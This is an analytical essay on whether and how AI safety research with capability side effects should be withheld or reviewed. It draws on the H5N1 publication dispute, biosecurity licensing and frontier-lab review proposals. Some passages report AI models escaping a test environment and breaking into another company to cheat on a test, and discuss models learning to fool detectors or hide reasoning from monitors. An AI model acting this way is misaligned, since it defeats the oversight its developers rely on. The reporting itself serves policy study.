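The biologists learned from their exchange what they were arguing about, though it did not produce a figure that both sides trusted. Before Fouchier wrote down his assumptions, a critic could only say that his laboratory seemed less safe than he claimed. Afterwards, anyone could see that three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, accounted for a factor of 100,000, and could ask for evidence about each. Two people who disagree about publishing an interpretability result could also write down their assumptions. If they find that they agree about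 *d* but differ about *r*, they can stop arguing about the paper and discuss whether a later arrival of AI would be safer.

Writing the numbers down also exposes inconsistent reasoning. For example, anyone who lowers *d* because someone else would soon have found the same result has to lower *b* too. A very small estimate of *d* also needs the same correction as Fouchier's 33 billion years, to allow for the chance that the estimate is wrong. If a researcher thinks a paper will bring AI forward by a few minutes, but there is a 1% chance that the true figure is 100 days, the expected acceleration is about one day.

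A relative measure may be enough for choosing between projects, as it was for some of Gryphon's comparisons. If two projects would bring dangerous AI forward by the same number of days and one would do twice as much for safety, that one is better whatever a day is worth. A funder could rank many proposals this way, but the ranking would not show how many to fund, because that depends on *r*. A threshold can help with that decision. The funder could calculate how valuable delay would have to be for a project to do more harm than good, and then judge only whether delay is likely to be that valuable.

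Better records of mistakes would improve some of the inputs to these estimates. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted biologists to copy aviation's system for reporting mistakes without blame. The US aviation regulator set up that system after a plane crashed near Washington in 1974, killing 92 people. A few weeks before the crash, another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake and warned only its own colleagues. Accident rates have since fallen to about a third of what they were, though improvements to aircraft must also have contributed. In 2016 the advisory board recommended a similar database for laboratories, but the White House guidance that followed did not include it.

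AI companies could keep a comparable record of each time a capabilities team uses a safety team's result and how much time or computing power it saves. After a few years, estimates of *d* would rest on more than a handful of famous cases. Estimates of *r* would improve much less, because they concern a catastrophe that has never happened, and nobody can repeat a delay to compare outcomes.

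## What withholding publication achieves

A team that thinks a result is too dangerous to publish may still want to share it with people who could use it well. In 2011, American officials tried to arrange this for two papers on bird flu. They failed, and both papers appeared in full the following year.

### Two papers on bird flu

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team in Rotterdam had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had obtained similar results. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts.

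US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It wanted the conclusions published so that health officials would learn that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals.

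The journals agreed, but *Science* did so on the condition that the US government provide a written plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who needed them (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also paused this kind of research for 60 days, and later extended the pause to about a year.

In February, 22 scientists and health officials at a World Health Organization meeting called for full publication. According to a presentation by Patterson (2012), they preferred publishing the complete papers later to publishing redacted ones sooner. The board then looked at revised versions of both papers. Fouchier had clarified that his virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. In March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods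 and conclusions after some changes. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought that the revised papers contained too little information for anyone to misuse them soon, and that knowing the mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could still help someone do serious harm. They also doubted the benefits, because viruses in nature might evolve differently and health officials were poorly equipped to detect a new strain before it spread. Michael Osterholm, a member who objected to the decision, wrote that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", as CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports.

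### Why redaction failed

Ken Berns, another board member, gave Holtcamp a more practical explanation for the reversal. There was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. Some members may therefore have voted for full publication because the alternative was unworkable, so the vote is weak evidence that the details were harmless.

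A sharing system would have had to include many people, because scientists all over the world watch for new flu strains. Suppose 200 laboratories receive the details, and each has a 1% chance of leaking them within a year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With ten laboratories it would be about 10%, but most of the scientists who could use the information would not have it.

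Export law was another obstacle. American export rules generally exempt research that scientists are free to publish. If the government restricts publication, the exemption may no longer apply, and a scientist might need a licence to send the details to a colleague abroad. The board acknowledged that many of the problems with a sharing system were legal.

The Dutch government also used export law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper to *Science*, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. It granted him a licence in late April 2012, after the US government accepted the board's advice. A Dutch court later upheld the licence requirement, but an appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 without settling whether such papers need a licence.

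By the time the board first met, it was also too late to keep the work secret. Fouchier had described his results in Malta, and the journals had copies of both papers. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, newspapers soon reported his remark that this was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Redaction could still have hidden the method, but not the fact that the experiment had worked.

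The attempt did delay the papers by several months. In that time the authors clarified their results, and the US government issued its March 2012 policy on reviewing the dual-use research it funds. In November 2012, NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* listed four signs that a bird flu paper might need restrictions: the altered virus could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, vaccines and other defences are inadequate, and misuse would require little extra information or skill. The board suggested that a delay might last until better defences were available.

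### What journals do now

When officials asked for the redactions, few journals had rules for such cases. Holtcamp describes a survey of 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers. Journals could also refuse a government request. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a paper on how an attacker could poison the American milk supply, although health officials had asked it not to.

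After the bird flu dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to examine worrying papers submitted to its journals. It has asked some authors for changes but has never rejected a paper on safety or security grounds, according to the National Academies' workshop record *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, which post papers before peer review, also screen them for dangerous material.

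Michael Imperiale, who was on the NSABB during the dispute, told the workshop that publication was "way too late" to try to stop dangerous research. Authors can take a rejected paper to another journal, and most reviewers do not know what to look for. Journals can still ask for changes that make a paper less useful to an attacker, but this only works if the author cooperates.

### Access tiers for pathogen data

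In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a system for sharing sensitive data with scientists without making it public. They worry about AI models for biology, which learn from large collections of genetic and protein data. When the developers of two such models left certain virus data out of training, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Keeping the most worrying new data off the open internet might therefore make dangerous models harder to build.

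The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. BDL-4 covers data that could teach a model how a virus with pandemic potential might become more dangerous than its natural form. Controls become stricter as the risk rises, and could include checking users' identities, recording what they do and limiting how much they can download.

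Scientists could use especially sensitive data without receiving a copy. They would send their software to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Some health researchers already work this way with medical records. A model trained on the most dangerous data would also have to stay on the secure computer, because anyone with a copy could use what it had learned.

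This would avoid some of the problems of 2012, because officials would set up the sharing system before scientists needed it, and the restrictions would apply before anyone posted the data. A large dataset is also easier to guard than an idea, since nobody can pass it on in conversation. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Jassi Pannu, who helped write it, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should post it where anyone can download it anonymously.

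The system would do less good if developers could build dangerous models from data that is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of how viruses behave are particularly important, but acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, they would have to revise the tiers. Tiers are also hard to apply to software. Jim Brase, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the National Academies workshop that people either have access to a biological design tool or they don't, and that its makers lose control of it once anyone else has it.

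### Choosing an audience for AI safety research

Most AI safety researchers who want to limit the spread of a result have no secure computers or access tiers. They can still choose who sees it first. In their 2023 post on interpretability, Hobbhahn and Chan described four ways to publish, from the smallest audience to the largest:

- a private document for a few trusted people, usually not including newcomers
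- a post on a forum such as LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where many readers care about alignment
- a preprint, which academics can find and cite
- a paper at a large conference, where most of the audience works on other things

They advised researchers to match the audience to the risk. A basic insight into how networks work could lead to better designs, so its discoverers should show it to a few trusted people first. A new method for detecting what a model knows is usually less risky, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk. Researchers who are unsure should ask someone more experienced.

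This is sensible advice because a team can share a result with a larger audience later but cannot take it back once it is published. But a forum post can reach far more people than its author expected. Neel Nanda's work on "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns a general rule after a long period of memorising examples, became widely known among academics after a thread about it spread on Twitter.

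Hobbhahn and Chan also gave a reason for secrecy unrelated to capabilities. If researchers publish all their tests for deception, companies may train models to pass those tests without making them honest. Keeping some tests private would give researchers an independent way to check for deception, but only if the people who train the model don't have those tests. Goodfire's suggestion of using different interpretability tools for training and for inspection is similar.

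### MIRI's private research

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it made a specific decision to release them, usually because it expected a safety benefit. Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, wanted its researchers to follow their ideas without worrying about whether each one would be safe to share. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism and show donors that the work was worth funding.

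In December 2020 MIRI announced that the main research it had pursued under this policy had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had much hope in it. By 2024 it was concentrating on policy and on warning the public about superintelligence. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since nobody working in the open had solved alignment either. But MIRI has released little of the research, so others cannot easily learn which ideas it tried or why they failed. They also cannot tell whether the policy kept any important capability insights from spreading.

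MIRI did not build large commercial models, so an idea it kept unpublished was unlikely to end up in one. A frontier lab that withheld its ideas could still use them in its own models.

### Google DeepMind's tighter rules

For years Google's AI researchers published many of their most important discoveries, including the transformer in 2017. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder. Papers now went through more reviews, and "strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months. The company's main motive was to avoid helping competitors.

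A six-month delay slows the spread of capabilities whatever the reason for it. DeepMind's rules may well slow it more than any policy safety researchers have adopted, since they apply to a large company's capability research. But a company that withholds results for profit will choose the ones that would help its competitors most, which may include safety methods. It also has a reason to withhold results that make its own products look bad. According to the *Financial Times*, one researcher said DeepMind had blocked a paper showing weaknesses in its Gemini model compared with OpenAI's GPT-4.

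Outsiders usually cannot tell which motive led a lab to withhold a paper. If the lab says that publishing it would be dangerous, other researchers would have to read the paper to judge whether that is true.

### The cryptography findings

A case involving encryption, rather than AI safety research, shows how much frontier labs can keep to themselves. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. For security reasons, they would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks.

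This case meets several of the conditions that the biosecurity board set out in 2012. An attacker could do serious harm with the information, and defenders can use the delay to prepare. Organisations can protect themselves by switching to the US government's new encryption standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and don't have these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. The need for secrecy should fall as more organisations switch.

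Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded an encryption company, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open research in which people tried to break each other's systems. If defenders stop looking for weaknesses, attackers may find them first. She also thinks it is unrealistic to expect mathematical discoveries to stay inside one country or a few AI labs.

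The history of cryptography supports her doubts about containment, although some secrets have lasted a long time. In 1973 a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ invented a method of encryption, and American academics rediscovered and announced it four years later. IBM discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers in 1974 and kept it secret after talks with the US National Security Agency, and academics did not publish it until about 1990. Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, but they made discoveries of this kind within the same few months, which is a reason to expect other labs to make them soon.

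Goldwasser's argument applies only partly to AI safety research. It is strongest when research finds an existing weakness that people can then repair. An interpretability result that makes models cheaper to train does not reveal a weakness of that kind. Withholding it may gain time, but the lab has no equivalent of the new encryption standards by which to judge when it can safely publish.

### A lab can use what it withholds

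In the bird flu dispute, officials feared that an outsider would read the papers and make the virus. Withholding the details would have reduced that danger, even though the scientists who made the virus already knew them. In AI safety research, the people most able to turn a result into a more powerful system often work for the lab that produced it, and they can still use the result if the lab keeps it private.

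Suppose the leading lab is 24 months from building a dangerous system and its nearest rival is 27 months away. A safety team discovers something that would save either lab two months:

| What happens to the result | Leading lab finishes | Rival finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | Month 24 | Month 27 |
| Its discoverers publish it and both labs use it | Month 22 | Month 25 |
| The leading lab keeps it private and uses it | Month 22 | Month 27 |
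| The rival keeps it private and uses it | Month 24 | Month 25 |

If the leading lab made the discovery, withholding it increases the lab's lead from three months to five but doesn't delay the first dangerous system. The lab could spend the extra two months on safety and still finish first. If it doesn't spend them on safety, secrecy has helped it commercially and kept a safety result from its rival.

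If the rival made the discovery, withholding it prevents the leading lab from finishing two months earlier. But the rival is then only one month behind, and both labs may take less care because the race is closer. The effect of withholding a result therefore depends on which lab has it and what that lab does with the time it gains.

To get the protection that biologists hoped for, a lab would have to keep the result from its own capabilities teams as well. This would be difficult where safety and capabilities researchers share code or work on the same models. It would also prevent the lab from using the result to make its products safer, which may have been the purpose of the research.

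The same problem arises with whole models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that people at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself. Mills also points out that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most alarming safety incidents. Keeping a model private stops customers from misusing it, but the model can still do harm inside the company or escape its controls, and staff can use it to build the next model.

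### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its Claude model had helped discover, neither of which affected any system in use (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One was on HAWK, a new digital signature method. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), outsiders could easily check this attack by running the code on a weaker version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovered the secret keys. The other attack, on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES, was harder to check. A computer-checked proof could help, but experts would still have to confirm that it proved the right statement.

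Claims about AI safety are usually harder to check than either attack. If a lab announces that a secret training method has made its model honest, outsiders can question the model, but they can't tell whether the method only taught it to pass honesty tests. They might notice a mistake if they could see the training data, repeat the work on another model, or try to fool any detector the method uses. Without the method, they have to trust the lab, which wants to sell the model.

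Secrecy does the most harm when the lab relies on the withheld work to decide that a model is safe. It may do little harm when the lab withholds only a capability insight that came up along the way. For example, a team studying deception might also find a way to train models with half the computing power. It could leave out the training method but publish its deception detector and the evidence that it works, so that other researchers could check the safety claim.

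But that works only if the detector does not depend on the same insight. If Bushnaq is right about interpretability, its most useful results will be hard to divide this way. The lab would then have to choose between letting others check its work and keeping the dangerous part private. It could show the full result to a few outsiders who promised not to share it, but they would need to be independent enough to criticise the lab and have enough access to test its claims.

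## Whether biosecurity-style review would work inside frontier labs

If a lab keeps the method behind a safety claim private, outside reviewers could still check the claim for everyone else. The 2026 US policy sets out such a procedure for risky biology research, and a hypothetical AI project can show which parts a frontier lab could copy.

Suppose an interpretability team wants to build a tool that reads a language model's internal activity and estimates whether the answer the model is writing is wrong. Staff could use this error detector to warn customers about doubtful answers. They could also use it in training, rewarding the model whenever the detector finds no error, much as Goodfire did with hallucinations. That training could make future models more capable, but it might also teach them to make errors that the detector misses.

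### Attestation and a list of outcomes

A biologist who applies for federal money must first state in writing whether the project could produce any of seven dangerous outcomes. The leader of the detector project would need a similar list for AI. A draft modelled on the biological one might name research that could:

- help a model hide its reasoning or actions from the people monitoring it
- weaken the safeguards that stop a model from helping attackers
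- help a model copy itself or operate outside its developers' control
- make a model much better at hacking or at designing weapons
- let AI systems do much more of the research that produces their successors
- greatly reduce the cost of training a model of a given ability

A team would often know whether its project was likely to help a model hide, escape or hack. Automating research and cutting training costs matter more for capability side effects, but many people at a frontier lab work on them every day. If every such project needed review, reviewers would receive a large part of the field's work.

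The biological policy avoids a similar problem by covering only work that could do serious harm to society. That test is harder to apply in AI because one altered virus could start a pandemic by itself, whereas a cheaper training method would be one of thousands of advances that contribute to a dangerous system. The leaders of almost all projects, including the detector, could truthfully attest that their own project would not cause a catastrophe.

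A list of technical outcomes would also miss harms that depend on a company's decisions, such as releasing a system that is safe enough to sell but too dangerous for society. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this a "dangerous valley".

*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) draws lessons for AI from the Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses US laboratories to work with listed pathogens and toxins. It concludes that lists work well for known hazards with known safeguards, but badly for extreme hazards that nobody understands yet. For AI, it recommends combining a list with case-by-case judgement, as Canada does for pathogens. A lab could send any project likely to help a model hide or escape straight to reviewers, and ask for a judgement about cost savings only when they might be unusually large.

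The lab would also have to decide when to ask for the attestation. Biologists make theirs when they apply for a grant, before the work starts. A frontier lab funds its own research, and a researcher there can test an idea the same day they have it. A detector that only reads a model's activity probably does little to advance capabilities. The larger side effect begins when someone uses it in training or publishes instructions for doing that. The most practical times to ask are therefore before the lab first trains a large model with the detector and before it shares the method with outsiders. By then, however, the team will already have a working tool and will want to use it.

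### Internal review

In biology, a group at the scientist's own institution reviews a risky project first. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, proposes the nearest equivalent for AI. Each lab would have a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with at least one member each from its technical safety, governance and security teams.

Board members would read a paper's abstract and skim the relevant parts to decide whether it needed a full review. If it did, they would advise the lab's leaders to publish it, withhold it or leave out certain details, perhaps within two weeks. Researchers could also send the board a short proposal before starting a project. OpenAI listed only 18 publications in 2022, and Wasil and colleagues expected a typical board to do three to ten full reviews a year.

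Such a board would know a lot about the error detector. Safety staff could judge whether training with it might ruin it as a detector, and security staff would know how easily someone could steal it. But the members would all work for the company that hoped to profit from it, and the safety member might have helped to build it. The biological policy requires reviewers to have no conflict of interest, which a lab could hardly guarantee using only its own employees. Wasil and colleagues also recognise that a member might fear retaliation for advising against a paper that excited the lab's leaders. Sending the board's written advice to outside reviewers too would partly address these problems, because the reviewers would know when the leaders had overruled it.

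The proposed board would review decisions to share papers and models, so it might also miss the detector entirely if the lab used it to train its own models and never published it. The side effect may be largest in those models.

### Weighing the detector's benefits and risks

A full assessment would need evidence about both uses of the detector. The team could train a small model with it and measure how much the model's general abilities improve. It could compare the detector's cost with the cost of having people or a larger AI model grade the same answers. It could also build a second detector, keep it out of training, and check whether it still catches the model's errors.

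These experiments are feasible, and reviewers would learn much more from them than from arguing about whether interpretability is good or bad in general. But reviewers would still have to guess how the method would work on larger models, how soon another lab would discover it, and how much a few weeks of faster progress would matter.

Reviewers at frontier labs would have few accepted methods for estimating risk. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies also seldom make claims about risk precise enough for an outsider to verify. Even biologists, who had records of laboratory accidents, could not agree on how large their risks were.

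A biologist can sometimes remove much of a project's danger while keeping much of its benefit, for example by studying a weakened strain. The detector's benefit and hazard are harder to separate, because the more accurately it finds errors, the more it helps safety staff and the more useful it is for training. A deliberately poor detector would be worse for both purposes, and a model could learn to fool it more easily.

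Wasil and colleagues suggest a questionnaire that requires less precise answers. It builds partly on Hendrycks and Mazeika's worksheet but focuses on decisions to share work. A team must imagine that the release led to a catastrophe, defined as 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and explain what might have happened. If the story is at least somewhat plausible, the team should consider other ways to release the work.

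Another question is what the lab would do if a rival had released the same work first, and whether it would then find powerful AI easier to build or feel pressure to move faster. If the lab's own capability researchers would welcome a rival's paper on the detector, the work has a capability side effect, and reviewers can see this without forecasting when dangerous AI will arrive. Wasil and colleagues warn that teams may treat the questionnaire as a formality or use it to justify a decision they have already made. Reviewers could reduce that risk by asking the capability researchers this question directly.

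### Containing software

A biologist's mitigation plan must keep the project out of the prohibited class. An equally strict plan for the detector would forbid anyone to train a model with it. That would remove most of the hazard, but the lab couldn't use the detector to make its models more truthful. A looser plan could let researchers train small models with the detector, require approval for large ones, and reserve another detector for checking the results.

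The lab would have to enforce this plan without the sealed rooms and air filters that contain a virus. It could restrict access to the detector's code and record each use. But anyone who understands the method can write it again, and people who leave for a rival take their knowledge with them.

Limiting how many people know the method would help prevent leaks. Wasil and colleagues calculate that if 500 employees know a secret and each has a 99.5% chance of keeping it, the chance of at least one leak is 92%. A lab could probably keep the method within a small interpretability team, but limiting access would be much harder once the people who train its main models started using it.

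The plan would also have to cover the models that the lab trained with the detector, because a model, unlike a virus, can look for a way to escape. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test. OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing.

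Wasil and colleagues propose a "responsive release" system for publication. A team would write up a risky finding, add a secure time stamp and store the paper in an encrypted archive. It would publish the paper when another team announced something similar, or could choose to do so after a set period. The time stamp would prove who made the discovery first. The physicist Robert Hooke protected his claim to his law of springs similarly, by first publishing it as an anagram.

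The detector's team could keep its training method secret under this system and immediately publish its evidence that the detector finds errors. Somebody would have to decide when a rival's paper was similar enough to end the secrecy, and the two teams would probably share the credit. These drawbacks are minor if the method is dangerous, but they may not seem minor to a young researcher who needs publications to find a job.

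### Who could act as the outside body

The US government can make biologists accept outside review because it pays for much of their research. Frontier labs get most of their money from investors and customers, so the threat of losing a grant would not worry them much.

The programme that Anderson-Samways and Acharya studied is a better model for private companies because laboratories need a licence to work with the listed pathogens, whoever funds the research. By 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, officials had suspended or revoked ten registrations. Officials can also forbid particular experiments. Between 2014 and 2021, laboratories asked whether 113 experiments needed special permission. Only 20 did, and officials refused eight of those.

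A similar law could require labs to hold a licence to train very large models, and to get outside approval for certain research in order to keep it. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the programme's record supports licensing AI research as well as finished products. They also found that federal inspectors mostly had the biology expertise they needed, but warned that governments have struggled to hire AI experts. Without such experts, officials would have to rely on the lab's own account of the detector.

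Until there is such a law, outside reviewers need the lab's permission. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has shown that they can still do a lot with it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But it attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Private examples in the company's report also led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

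Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review and did neither. METR (2026) had already published a review in May, which found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a survey with too small a sample and questions that were not specific enough. So an outside group can publicly disagree with the lab that gave it access, at least when the lab tolerates criticism.

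However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Reviewers of the detector would need to see its code and training results, which are also what a rival would most like to see.

METR faced this difficulty when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because a detailed explanation of why a training method is dangerous may also show why it is worth copying. An outside body could therefore often publish its verdict on a capability side effect but not its reasons.

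Private access was still useful. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers who saw only the public version would have thought the company was further from a factor of 2.

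Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff and that some of its own staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and an accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit.

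A government body would be more independent, but it would also need access and authority. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that companies have no obligation to listen to such evaluators.

Outside evaluators may get better access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving them ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. If Anthropic let them examine a new training signal before using it on a large model, they could do much of the work of an outside review of the detector, though they could not stop the company from going ahead.

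### Ninety days and a yearly check

The biology board aims to give its advice within 90 days. METR estimated that Anthropic has recently been improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. At that pace, the models improve as much on these tasks during a 90-day review as they did in six months of the earlier period. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or three times the old one. A 90-day review could therefore be equivalent to anywhere from about four to nine months of the earlier progress.

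METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the overall estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Interpretability questions often have less clear answers, so the field may be speeding up less. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

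AI is also taking over research planning. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Two consecutive 90-day reviews would have taken up that whole period.

If Claude led the detector project, the lab would have to decide who should sign the attestation. A human supervisor could sign it, but might understand the experiments less well than a biologist understands experiments they designed. AI agents could also try hundreds of versions of the detector in a week, too many for reviewers to approve individually. Reviewers would have to approve a range of experiments in advance, with limits on model size and the purpose of the training.

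Scientific journals have a similar problem. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet et al., 2026) argues that human peer review cannot cope with AI agents that produce large numbers of plausible papers.

METR's study of Anthropic gives an idea of how many human reviewers would be needed. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people 11 weeks, which is most of the 90 days. If 20 projects a year each needed that much work, a single lab would need about 11 full-time reviewers. Most projects would need less, but the number of projects is likely to grow as agents do more research.

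AI reviewers could help with the first screening. Claude has already reviewed part of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). But Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said the AI tools that investigators used to go through the records of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were "super, super unreliable", Gioino reports. AI would also be judging research that might change its own training, so people should make the final decision on anything the screening flags.

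A yearly check would come too late for the detector, because by then the lab might have used it on several new models. Under the biological policy, scientists must also stop and report if their research or its circumstances become more dangerous. An AI version could rely mainly on that rule, with the lab reassessing the detector before using it on a more capable model or for a new kind of task.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case. During limited internal use, a model trained to work for long periods failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught. The company paused access to the model and used what it had learned to write new tests, and it would have made little sense to wait for an annual review before doing so.

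While one lab waits for review, its rivals can continue. A biologist whose competitor publishes first loses credit, and perhaps a grant, but an AI lab may lose its lead to a less careful company, which could then build the first dangerous system. Rules that applied to every lab in a country would remove most of the disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not foreign ones. The problem is smaller if reviewers delay only a few unusually dangerous uses, since a lab that pauses one training method can continue the rest of its work.

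### What labs review now

Labs' safety frameworks mostly start from a model and the harm it could do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes labs' promises to stop releasing or developing a model if it gains a dangerous ability before safeguards are ready. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises policies such as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's for focusing on testing before public release.

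Since then, more attention has turned to what happens before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argued that labs' own use of their most advanced systems is a key source of both benefits and risks. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues), Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic now has a process for reviewing models before its staff start using them. OpenAI's pause also concerned a model in internal use.

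These reviews happen earlier, but they still concern models. Reviewers would first see the error detector after the lab had trained a model with it. They might correctly judge that model safe to use without considering whether the method would help the lab, or its rivals, build a more dangerous one.

Anthropic also watches for a sharp acceleration in AI research, which is closer to measuring capability side effects. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that after a later METR study, Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had passed the point it calls "dramatic acceleration". (RSI is recursive self-improvement,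 in which AI builds better AI.) But a company-wide measure of acceleration does not show how much any one project contributed.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton suggests a simpler rule that labs use only publicly released models for their own research. Outsiders could check this more easily than they could judge hundreds of projects, and they could see how capable the models doing the research were. But the rule might tempt a lab to release a model too early so that its researchers could use it, and it would not stop anyone from using the error detector to train the next model.

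Wasil and colleagues mention a committee at Google DeepMind that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations, so reviewing projects would not be completely new to frontier labs. A lab with a committee like that could have it ask about capability side effects instead of creating another body.

### Whether review would slow safety work most

Safety researchers have good reason to fear that review meant to favour safety would mainly slow their own work. They spend their time thinking about how AI could go wrong, so they would probably report more of their projects. A capability researcher could describe the same project as a routine way to reduce mistakes. If a three-month safety project then waits 90 days for approval, it takes twice as long, while the capability project finishes on time.

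Safety staff would also have to do many of the reviews. If five board members each spent two days on every full review, ten reviews a year would take 100 working days, or a little under half of one researcher's year. If automated research increased the number to 100, the reviews would take more than four researchers working full time.

Some evidence from biology suggests that licensing discourages useful work. A former inspector told Anderson-Samways and Acharya about a professor who avoided the listed pathogens because of the rules, and a senior official at a secure laboratory said that one of its scientists faced a year's wait for registration. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers said they had spent research money on required security improvements. But a wider literature review found contradictory evidence on whether the licensing programme had held back research.

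A lab can avoid much of the delay if only a few projects need a full review. Suppose it has 100 safety projects that each take three months. If all of them wait another three months, the average time doubles. If reviewers clear 95 after reading a summary and only five have to wait, the average rises by 5%. The licensing programme offers some evidence that this kind of screening can work, since more than 80% of the experiments that laboratories asked about did not need special permission.

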